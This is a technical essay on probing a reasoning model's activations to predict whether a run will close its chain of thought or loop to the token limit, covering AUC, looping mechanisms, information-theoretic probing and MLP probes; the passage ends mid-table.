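# Nonlinear, multi-layer and sliding-window probes for predicting whether a reasoning model will finish

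## What convergence means here, and the experiment behind the three proposals

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It ends the chain of thought with a marker, then writes the answer.

On hard problems, some runs never get that far (a run is one complete generation by the model on one problem). The model keeps writing, often repeating the same few sentences, until it reaches the token limit set by its operator. These runs use more computation than any others and almost never produce a usable answer. A system that detected them early could stop them, which engineers call early exit, and use the computation for something else.

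In July 2026 Oladri, Jawahar and Mohamed looked inside one reasoning model for an early sign of whether it would finish, and found a weak one. They used about the simplest tool available, a linear classifier reading one layer of the network at one moment. Near the end of their paper they suggested, but did not test, three ways to get more information from the same internals: nonlinear classifiers, several layers read together, and a sliding window of readings over time. Judging whether any of these is likely to work requires knowing what the experiment measured, starting with what "convergence" means.

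### Three senses of "convergence"

Oladri and colleagues define a run as convergent if the marker that closes the thinking phase appears before the token ceiling. This label can be assigned without reading or judging the reasoning. "Convergence" follows this definition below.

In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025), convergence instead means that the model's answer has stopped changing. Liu and Wang cut chains of thought short at successive points and had the model answer from what it had written so far. The answer often settled well before the reasoning ended, which made the rest of the text redundant. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, stopping based on the answer's consistency saved over 40% of the tokens, and accuracy went up. They also trained a rule to decide when to stop from the model's internal activations. Their paper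 is about runs that finish later than they need to, while the July 2026 experiment is about runs that never finish.

Correctness is separate from both of these. A run can end its thinking phase on time, with an answer that has not changed for pages, and still be wrong. It can also reach the right answer and fail to stop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe this in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which very often works out the answer, starts to present it, and then gets stuck repeating that it will now produce the answer in plain text. Such a run has converged by Liu and Wang's standard but would fail a test of whether generation ends.

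Much of the research on reading a model's internals during reasoning is about whether the final answer will be correct, and very little is about whether the run will end. The two outcomes are closely associated in the data below, so results on correctness are relevant to convergence, but they don't necessarily apply to it.

### Activations, probes and AUC

A typical language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer takes in a vector of numbers, revises it and passes it to the next layer. The vector at a given layer for a given token is called an activation (many papers write "hidden state"). The model that Oladri and colleagues studied has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 coordinates. After the model has written 150 tokens of reasoning, there are 28 activations for token 150 and 28 for every earlier token.

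A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input and predicts some property of the run. The model itself stays frozen and only the probe learns. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds everything up:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄h₃₅₈₄ + b

Here h is the activation, w the learned weights and b a constant. Logistic regression, the standard way of fitting such a probe, turns the sum into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and picks the weights that make the known outcomes of the training runs most probable. If the probe predicts well on runs it was not trained on, the activation carries some information about the outcome that a weighted sum can pick up. This does not show that the model uses that information.

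The probe has to be tested on runs it was not trained on, because a probe with 3,584 weights can fit 200 training runs perfectly without learning anything that helps predict new runs. When data are scarce, researchers usually use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits 200 runs into five groups of 40, trains the probe on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been the test set once. The reported figure is the average over the five tests.

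The score for each test is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one converged and one non-converged run in which the probe gave the converged run the higher score, with a tie counting as half. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) writes it in this form. Suppose a probe scores five runs as follows.

| Run | Did it converge? | Probe's score |
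|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 |
| B | yes | 0.60 |
| C | yes | 0.35 |
| D | no | 0.50 |
| E | no | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the three converged runs with each of the two others gives six pairs. Runs A and B both score higher than D and E. Run C scores higher than E but lower than D. The probe therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If C and D had tied, that pair would have counted as half, and the AUC would have been 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

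The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change with the cut-off for raising an alarm. It also does not reward a classifier for always predicting the more common outcome. If 62% of runs converge, a rule that always predicts convergence is right 62% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same score and every pair is a tie. This matters for AUCs close to 0.6, which are easy to misread as accuracies.

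### The experiment of July 2026

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still use it often because anyone can download it and read its activations.

Oladri and colleagues gave the model 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest, from 1983 to 2024. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and capped each run at 10,000 tokens.

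Almost every run either closed the thinking phase cleanly or repeated itself until it reached the ceiling. The paper reports convergence rates of 56.5% (113 of 200 runs) and 62.0% (124 of 200) from two passes of generation. In the pass with the higher rate, 90.3% of the converged runs had the right answer, compared with 6.6% of the others. Oladri and colleagues attribute the 6.6% mostly to the model having memorised some answers from old exams, and the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, which postdates the training data.

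Predicting whether a run will finish is attractive because runs that finish and runs that don't differ in accuracy by 84 percentage points. A reliable early prediction would separate runs that are nearly all correct from runs that are nearly all wrong, without anyone checking the answers.

Oladri and colleagues saw no sign at 10,000 tokens that the failed runs would have finished with a higher limit, but they concede that they cannot rule this out for some of them. Pipis and colleagues provide some support for their view. They gave the same model a limit of 30,000 tokens on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, also with greedy decoding, and 49% of its responses ended up looping. The problems only partly overlap and the criterion for failure is different, but tripling the limit evidently does not eliminate the failure.

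Oladri and colleagues recorded activations at fixed token positions, or checkpoints, between token 50 and token 300, early in the thinking phase. They trained each logistic probe on the 3,584 coordinates of a single layer at a single checkpoint, with the run's eventual outcome as the label. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on seven behavioural features that need no access to the network's layers. These features come from repetition statistics and from token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If they predicted the outcome as well as the activations did, there would be no need to look inside the model to make the prediction.

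The main result comes from layer 20 at token 150, where the probe reached an AUC of 0.608 (±0.080 in five-fold cross-validation). This means that, given one run that will converge and one that won't, the probe ranks them correctly about 61% of the time.

A sweep over nine checkpoints at layer 16 shows how the signal behaves over time, and how it compares with the baseline.

| | Lowest AUC of nine checkpoints | Highest AUC of nine checkpoints |
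|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, layer 16 | 0.561 | 0.615 |
| Seven behavioural features | 0.533 | 0.595 |

The activation probe was ahead at eight of the nine checkpoints, by 0.035 on average. (Its best checkpoint at layer 16 is 0.007 higher than the layer-20 figure in the abstract, but that difference is meaningless with so few runs.) Because all nine checkpoints come from the same runs, they are not independent evidence, so Oladri and colleagues tested the sweep as a whole. They compared the real result with 100,000 random permutations and got p = 0.063. This means chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about six times in a hundred, above the customary threshold of five. The abstract correctly describes a modest signal that the sample is too small to confirm, but the paper's conclusion goes too far by treating the signal as established.

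Assuming the signal is real, Oladri and colleagues offer three guesses about what the probe might be detecting at token 150, when the text still looks normal. The model may have formed a better or worse representation of the problem in its first few sentences. It may already have committed to a strategy, productive or otherwise. Or the activation may contain something like an implicit estimate of how well things are going. They did not try to distinguish between these explanations, and say that doing so would require experiments that intervene on the activations.

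Another possibility is that the probe detects how hard the problem is. Greedy decoding gives one run per problem, so a high AUC cannot by itself separate information about this attempt from information about the problem, as Bulut shows for the related task of predicting correctness. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small distilled model, looped in 51% of greedy responses on hard AIME problems and 13% on easy ones. The source of the signal may not matter much for early exit, since a run that won't finish because the problem is too hard is still worth stopping. It matters more for the three proposals, because a signal about the problem should already be present in the prompt, and watching the run would add little.

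### Why distilled models loop

Pipis and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, give the fullest account of the failure so far. They count a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. This test is strict; looser versions flagged many harmless repetitions, such as a formula the model kept reusing.

With greedy decoding, every reasoning model tested looped some of the time. Within a family, the smaller models looped more. The distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly could not loop much more than the teacher does, so some of the looping must come from imperfect learning.

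They propose two ways in which this happens. In the first, the teacher reaches a point in the reasoning where it usually takes a productive next step but, with probability p, goes back to restate something. Restating is easy to imitate, but the productive step may be hard for the student to distinguish from n − 1 plausible alternatives. If training rewards the student for matching the teacher's probabilities, the best it can then do is assign p to going back and (1 − p)/n to each of the n candidates. With p = 0.3 and five candidates, each candidate gets 0.14. The teacher would move forward 70% of the time, but the student's single most probable move is to go back. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable move, so the student returns to the same point and makes the same choice again.

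Pipis and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a small transformer, trained from scratch, had to navigate a branching graph. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the branching point, and reached the goal 5.48% of the time. Picking a branch at random would have reached it 20% of the time.

The second mechanism needs no hard step. When several options are about equally good, a trained model slightly prefers one or two of them, and it tends to prefer the same ones whenever a similar choice comes up. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into the same choice every time. In the toy task, this lowered accuracy to 44%, and adding a little randomness to the choice of tokens restored it to about 99%. In addition to both mechanisms, the more often a model has written a sentence, the more likely it is to write that sentence again next.

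Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain how far the toy results apply to real models. In one suggestive case, they cut a looping response by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and let the teacher continue from there, and the teacher did not get stuck.

Internal measurements fit this picture. Duan, Pang and colleagues (*Circular Reasoning*, 2026) examined the internal states of several reasoning models as they entered loops. Entropy drops towards zero when a loop begins, and after a few cycles the activations for the same token in successive repetitions are almost identical. In two models they examined closely, a linear classifier separated looping from normal states with an AUC of at least 0.998. They also found that models start repeating ideas in different words some time before they repeat themselves word for word.

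So a loop in progress is trivially easy to detect from activations. Oladri and colleagues got their 0.61 on a much harder task, since at token 150 there is usually no loop yet. If the first mechanism above is the main one, the run fails when the model meets a step it cannot handle, which may come thousands of tokens later.

How far these results generalise depends partly on the randomness of decoding. DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for its R1 models because it can cause repetition, and recommends a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of around 0.6. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite the work on looping as evidence that the failure also occurs under standard settings. That work gives the claim only limited support. Pipis and colleagues found that looping falls as temperature rises and largely disappears at the higher settings, although the small models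 still write longer responses than they should. Duan and colleagues, whose main comparison used a decoding set-up they call balanced, saw the same 7B model loop on only two of the thirty AIME 2025 problems (6.67%). A non-convergence rate of around 40% is probably due in large part to greedy decoding. In ordinary use, a probe would have to detect rarer failures, perhaps of a somewhat different kind.

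### The three proposals

Oladri and colleagues do not claim to have built anything usable. They write that a working early-exit system would need substantially better discrimination than about 0.61. A system acting on such a score would stop many runs that were going to succeed.

Their first suggestion is to replace the linear probe with a nonlinear one, and they mention two types. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) passes the activation through at least one intermediate layer of nonlinear units before giving a score. An attention-based classifier learns how much weight to put on different parts of its input. They reason that a linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information one could extract. If the outcome depends on a combination of coordinates that no weighted sum can express, a more flexible probe might detect what a linear one misses.

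The second proposal is to combine activations from several layers. Reportedly, layer 20 gave the strongest signal, but other layers also carried one. Combining layers could help if they hold different information. Otherwise, the gain would be limited to averaging out some noise.

The last proposal, which they call temporal integration, is to probe a sliding window of checkpoints instead of a single position. They give no argument for it beyond that contrast, but the layer-16 sweep provides one, since the probe did better than chance at every checkpoint from token 50 on. As with layers, how much a second checkpoint helps depends on how much information it adds to the first.

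The three proposals come with the condition that evaluation sets should be much larger than 200 runs, both to tighten the estimates and to make more expressive probes feasible. This condition may matter more than the proposals themselves. The linear probe already has 3,584 weights to fit from about 160 training runs in each fold, and all three proposals would add either more weights or more choices for the experimenter.

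No direct test of the proposals on convergence seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest work came before the proposals, in January 2026, when Duan and colleagues computed a linear score for each sentence a model wrote, accumulated the scores during the run, and raised an alarm when the total stayed high. On the same 7B model, this caught 74% of loops before the repetition began, by about 1,660 tokens on average, and gave false alarms on 24% of normal runs. That is a much stronger result than an AUC of 0.61 would suggest, but the task was easier. The problems came from LoopBench, a set of 700 that Duan and colleagues built to provoke loops, and the alarm could sound at any point before the loop, whereas the probes of Oladri and colleagues had to make a prediction within the first 300 tokens.

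## Information that is present and information a probe can use

Oladri and colleagues argue for a nonlinear probe on the grounds that a linear one gives only a lower bound on the extractable information. Most of this argument is correct, but the step that early exit depends on doesn't follow from the rest.

### The lower-bound argument

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The activation at a checkpoint carries some amount of information about whether the run will converge.
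2. No probe can extract more than that amount, so whatever the linear probe extracts is a lower bound on it.
3. An MLP can imitate any linear probe and can also compute things that no linear probe can. The best possible MLP is therefore at least as good as the best possible linear probe.
4. So an MLP trained on these activations will predict convergence better than the linear probe did.

Information theory makes the first step precise. Let Y be the outcome of a run and X the activation. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone looks at X. When 62% of runs converge,

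H(Y) = −0.62 log₂ 0.62 − 0.38 log₂ 0.38 ≈ 0.958 bits

which is slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty left for an ideal observer who knows X. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The second step uses the data processing inequality, I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function f, where X is the activation and Y is the outcome. A probe computes its score from the activation, so the score can't contain more information about the outcome than the activation does.

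Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the bound itself. A probe gives each run a probability of converging, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over the whole population of runs, this average can't fall below H(Y|X). Hence

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

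and the bound gets tighter as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones.

An AUC can be roughly converted to bits. If the scores of converged and non-converged runs follow two normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.608 corresponds to about 0.026 bits, less than 3% of the 0.958 bits available. That seems to leave a lot of room for a better probe.

The fourth step fails because it replaces the best possible MLP with a trained one. A trained probe's loss on new runs is the loss of the best probe in its family plus a penalty for learning from limited data. A richer family lowers the loss of the best probe but usually raises the penalty. Pimentel and colleagues ran into this when they predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and from simple word vectors that ignore context. Since an activation identifies its word,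 BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as the word vectors. Yet the estimated gain from using BERT was zero or negative in six of the languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, even with almost 38,000 training tokens and the best of 50 trained networks. They blame the finite training set. With about 160 training runs in each fold, it is even less certain whether an MLP will have a lower loss than a linear probe.

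The score of 0.608 may also be unreliable as a lower bound. Oladri and colleagues replaced each AUC with max(AUC, 1 − AUC), to allow for a probe with reversed labels. But a supervised probe learns from the training runs which label is which, so this correction can only raise the scores. With folds of 40 runs, the AUC of random scores would average roughly 0.58 if they corrected each fold, and 0.53 if they corrected only the average of the five.

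### When the prompt fixes the outcome

If greedy decoding is exactly deterministic, the same prompt always produces the same tokens, so the prompt determines whether the run converges. Someone with the prompt and unlimited compute could predict the outcome with certainty before the model writes its first token. The mutual information between prompt and outcome therefore equals the outcome's full entropy, 0.958 bits.

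The activations appear to keep the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in standard transformers, under mild assumptions about training, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and never found two prompts with the same activations. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. Still, an activation of 3,584 coordinates at 16 bits each can hold 57,344 bits, far more than it takes to identify a contest problem.

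An ideal probe could therefore work out the prompt from the activation, run a copy of the model for up to 10,000 tokens, and check whether it stops. This probe would have an AUC of 1, but it would be useless for early exit because it would take as much compute as the run it is supposed to save. Recovering the prompt is also hard in practice. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work.

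In this idealised case, all the information is "extractable", whatever the linear probe's score. The gap between 0.026 and 0.958 bits is therefore not evidence that a practical probe can close any of that gap. That depends on how easily a probe can read the information.

Actual greedy decoding falls short of the ideal. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same distilled 7B model on AIME 2024 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the terms, and the hardware set-up changes that order. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the run then takes a different course. The effect depends on the number format:

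| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of response length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0 |

Oladri and colleagues used FP16, which probably explains why their two passes gave 113 and 124 converged runs. They attribute the difference to the sampling variability expected with 200 runs, but both passes used the same problems and greedy decoding, so an exactly deterministic process would have given the same count twice. At least 11 problems changed outcome, and possibly many more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In one test with Qwen3-8B, described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing the batch altered a greedy response from as early as token 58. The information at token 150 is therefore not quite complete,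 and it would be less complete with random sampling.

The prompt nevertheless contains a lot of easily accessible information. AIME problems run from 1 to 15, roughly in order of difficulty. In the first pass, 18 of the 59 runs on problems 11 to 15 converged, compared with 95 of the 141 runs on problems 1 to 10. A rule that predicts convergence for problems 1 to 10 and failure for the rest has an AUC of 0.66, higher than the activation probe's 0.608. This comparison is approximate because the probe's labels come from the second pass. The full problem number has a correlation of 0.431 with convergence, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.75. Oladri and colleagues correctly cite that correlation to show that difficulty explains less than 19% of the variance, but the problem number still predicts convergence better than anything they obtained from the activations.

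The problem's text does not include its number, but if the activation identifies the problem, it contains whatever makes the later problems harder. The linear probe extracted little of this information. The information may not be encoded linearly, in which case an MLP could help. Or 160 runs may have been too few to find the right direction in 3,584 dimensions, in which case an MLP would probably do worse. An AUC of 0.608 is compatible with both explanations.

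Earlier probing work suggests that a probe can extract some information about the outcome right after the question, at least on easier material. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe that uses the activation at that point to predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer trivia questions correctly. The method worked less well on mathematical reasoning.

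### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes the limits of the observer into account. Choose a family V of predictors, for example all linear probes. The observer may use any member of V and nothing else. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y|X)

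(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since no single member may reach the minimum.) H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for an observer who can't see X and has to give every run the same probability. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family it can be much lower.

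In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Runs usually converge when the signs agree.

| h₁ | h₂ | Share of runs that converge | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 80% | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 20% | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 20% | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 80% | +1 |

Half of all runs converge, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Given both coordinates, the outcome is an 80–20 split with an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits. A linear probe can use none of this information. Raising the weight on either coordinate helps on some rows and hurts equally on others, so the best the probe can do is give every run a probability of 50%, for an AUC of 0.5. An MLP can compute whether the two coordinates have the same sign, so it can use the full 0.278 bits and reach an AUC of 0.80.

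Suppose a later layer of the model calculates the product h₁ × h₂ and stores it as a third coordinate. The mutual information is still 0.278 bits, because the product follows from the first two coordinates. But a linear probe can now use all 0.278 bits by putting a weight of 1.39 on the product and zero on the rest. The data processing inequality holds for ideal observers, who could have done the multiplication themselves, but not for observers restricted to V, for whom processing that V can't carry out may raise the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point about learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from nothing but the rules of its games, and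 by the classical measures it gained almost no information.

Generating text, like computation across layers, can make information easier for a probe to use. Under deterministic decoding, the activation at token 5,000 contains no more information about the outcome than the one at the end of the prompt, but by then a failing run may be visibly looping. Duan and colleagues' linear classifier separated looping from normal states almost perfectly. This processing is the best theoretical reason to expect better predictions from later layers and checkpoints, though performance need not rise steadily. In the layer sweep of Oladri and colleagues, the AUC rises from 0.536 at layer 0 to 0.608 at layer 20, then falls to 0.541 at the last layer. If that pattern is more than noise, the information first becomes easier to read and then harder.

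The same reasoning applies to comparisons between activations and text. A model computes its activations from the prompt and the tokens so far, so a powerful enough model given the same text could match any probe. Whether activations predict better therefore depends on the text-based predictor they are compared with. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the activations after 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text and 0.641 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model did better than both of these text baselines, and across questions the activations no longer beat every text-based predictor. The seven behavioural features in the convergence experiment are also a weak baseline, so beating them shows only that the activations are more convenient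 than those seven numbers. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises this comparison as usable information beyond a baseline, which is how much a family of probes gains when it gets the activation in addition to the baseline features.

Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in estimating V-information from a sample. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V. With 160 runs and 90% confidence, the part that doesn't depend on V is at least 0.39 bits, about fifteen times the 0.026 bits estimated above. Real errors are usually much smaller than such bounds, but with 160 runs this one is too loose to show that the estimate is accurate.

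### How powerful should a probe be?

Researchers who study language argued about this question well before reasoning models existed. They worried that a powerful probe might learn the task on its own, in which case its success would reveal little about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these meaningless labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

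| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on the real task may come from its capacity, and they prefer selective probes.

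Pimentel and colleagues reject the view that probes should be kept simple. They argue that the strongest probe gives the tightest bound on the information in a representation, and that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding that the representation encodes it. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They accept the awkward consequence that, because BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They recommend that researchers study how easily information can be extracted, but don't say how to measure this.

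The control tasks also have a problem, because they assume that activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this assumption. Its method prompts the model for predictions instead of training a classifier on top, yet it still scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

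Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of ease of extraction. They ask how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the end:

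L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of classes. A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well has a longer code because it predicts the early blocks poorly. On the first layer of ELMo, an MLP reached 97.5% accuracy with real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% with random ones. That difference looks modest, but the codes took 96 and 515 kilobits respectively.

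This measure is easier to apply to convergence than selectivity is. Words recur between training and test sets, so a probe can memorise random labels for them. In the convergence data each problem occurs only once, so a probe of any size can only guess the random label of a problem it hasn't seen. Every control probe would score about 0.5, and selectivity would just be the AUC minus that constant. Control tasks are still informative when several readings share something, such as their position in the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds such a control by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat that control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUC on average in the two models tested.

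A description length, by contrast, is easy to interpret for 200 runs. A code that uses only the overall convergence rate needs about 192 bits to send all the outcomes. If an MLP probe needs more than that, the activations have not helped it at this sample size. Even a probe that was fully trained from the start would save only 0.026 bits per run, or about 5 bits in total.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) defends flexible probes with a counting argument. A probe whose weights can store only P bits can't memorise N random labels when N is much larger than P, so high training accuracy must then reflect something in the model. The argument doesn't apply here, because the labels of 160 runs amount to at most 160 bits, far less than 3,584 weights can store.

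### Choosing a probe for prediction or for explanation

Stopping runs that won't finish requires a predictor that works well on new problems and takes little compute. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the model had already computed that it was unlikely to finish or the probe infers this from the model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe therefore fits, provided that performance is measured on runs outside the training set. With only a few hundred runs to train on, the best predictor may well be a linear probe, or a small model that estimates the problem's difficulty from its text.

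Someone who wants to know what the model represents has reason to limit the probe's capacity. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained only linear probes to estimate how far along a chain of thought was, so as not to confuse the model's computation with the probe's. They still warn that their probes may partly be picking up token position and typical length. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, instead varies the probe's capacity. It trains MLPs of increasing width on both real and shuffled labels and tests whether extra width helps more with the real ones.

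According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), even a linear probe can decode almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough layer of random nonlinear features, whether or not the network uses that property. In the two-coordinate example, a linear probe could therefore decode the product h₁ × h₂ by accident. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that some nonlinear probes are acceptable for this purpose and proposes the criterion that the family of probes should not depend on the arbitrary coordinates in which a network stores its activations.

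Oladri and colleagues want to improve early exit, and they also conclude that reasoning models "encode convergence fate in their internal state". An MLP that reached an AUC of 0.8 on new problems would be a real advance for early exit. But it would support the claim about encoding less well than a linear probe with the same score, because the MLP might have computed the problem's difficulty itself.

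## MLP probes on a single activation

An MLP probe can take exactly the same input as the linear probe of Oladri and colleagues: one activation, from one layer, at one token. With a single hidden layer of m units, it computes

u = ReLU(Wh + c)

z = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + v_m u_m + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, and W is a matrix of weights with m rows and 3,584 columns. Each row produces a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and c adds a constant to each sum. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting m numbers are the hidden units. As in a linear probe, the probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers using weights v, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p that the run converges.

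Training adjusts W, c, v and b together to make the known outcomes as probable as possible. Unlike in logistic regression, the final weights can depend on the random starting weights, so two MLPs trained on the same runs may rank new runs differently.

Without the ReLU, the probe would be linear despite its hidden layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

Even with the ReLU, an MLP can't always improve on a linear probe's AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the chance of convergence always rises with some weighted sum of the coordinates, a linear probe with those weights already puts the runs in the best possible order, whatever the shape of the curve. An MLP could give more accurate probabilities, but its AUC would be no higher. It can raise the AUC only if the relationship changes direction (say, convergence is most likely at middling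 values of some feature) or if the effect of one feature depends on another.

### A case where only nonlinearity helps

The earlier example of two matching signs is clearer if the signs fully determine the outcome. Let a and b be two features of the activation, each +1 or −1, and let a run converge exactly when a = b.

| a | b | Converges? | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
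| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + k. To separate the classes, this score must be positive in both rows that converge, so w₁ + w₂ + k > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + k > 0. Adding these inequalities gives k > 0. The score must also be negative in the other two rows, and adding those inequalities gives k < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

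Two hidden units solve the problem by computing |a + b|, which is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they don't. Subtracting 1 gives a score of +1 for every run that converges and −1 for every run that doesn't.

This looks easy in the example because there are only two features, but an activation with 3,584 coordinates has 3,584 × 3,583 / 2 = 6,420,736 pairs of coordinates. Neither a nor b correlates with the outcome on its own, so checking coordinates one at a time doesn't show which two to combine.

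A rough calculation shows that, with only 160 training runs, irrelevant pairs of coordinates can appear to predict convergence. Suppose the coordinates were random signs unrelated to convergence. Whether two coordinates had the same sign would match the outcome in about 80 of the 160 runs for a typical pair, but in about 112 runs, or 70%, for the best of the 6.4 million pairs. A genuinely predictive pair would still stand out if it matched in 80% of runs, but not if it matched in 61%, about the strength of the signal the linear probe found, because roughly 18,000 irrelevant pairs would do at least as well.

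Real training doesn't check pairs one by one, and real activations aren't random signs. If a and b account for much of the variation between activations, an MLP may find them fairly quickly. But a and b may be directions spread across many coordinates, in which case there are far more than 6.4 million candidate pairs.

### Predicting success before the first token

The most relevant large comparison of linear and MLP probes tested how well they predict correctness. On hard problems, correctness and convergence are nearly the same label. In the hardest third of their AIME problems, Oladri and colleagues found that every converged run was right and every other run was wrong.

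Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether it would solve a problem. Their MLP had 256 hidden units. For both types of probe, they chose the layer, token position and strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) using validation data, then evaluated the chosen probe once on separate test problems.

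Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained linear and MLP probes on activations from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. The probes predicted whether the most common of five sampled answers was right. At high reasoning, the linear probe had an average AUC of 0.64 over three mathematical test sets, and the MLP had 0.76. The researchers suggest that long reasoning leaves the signal in the activations but makes it less linearly separable.

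The results for the individual test sets don't support this very well.

| Test set, high reasoning | Test problems | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
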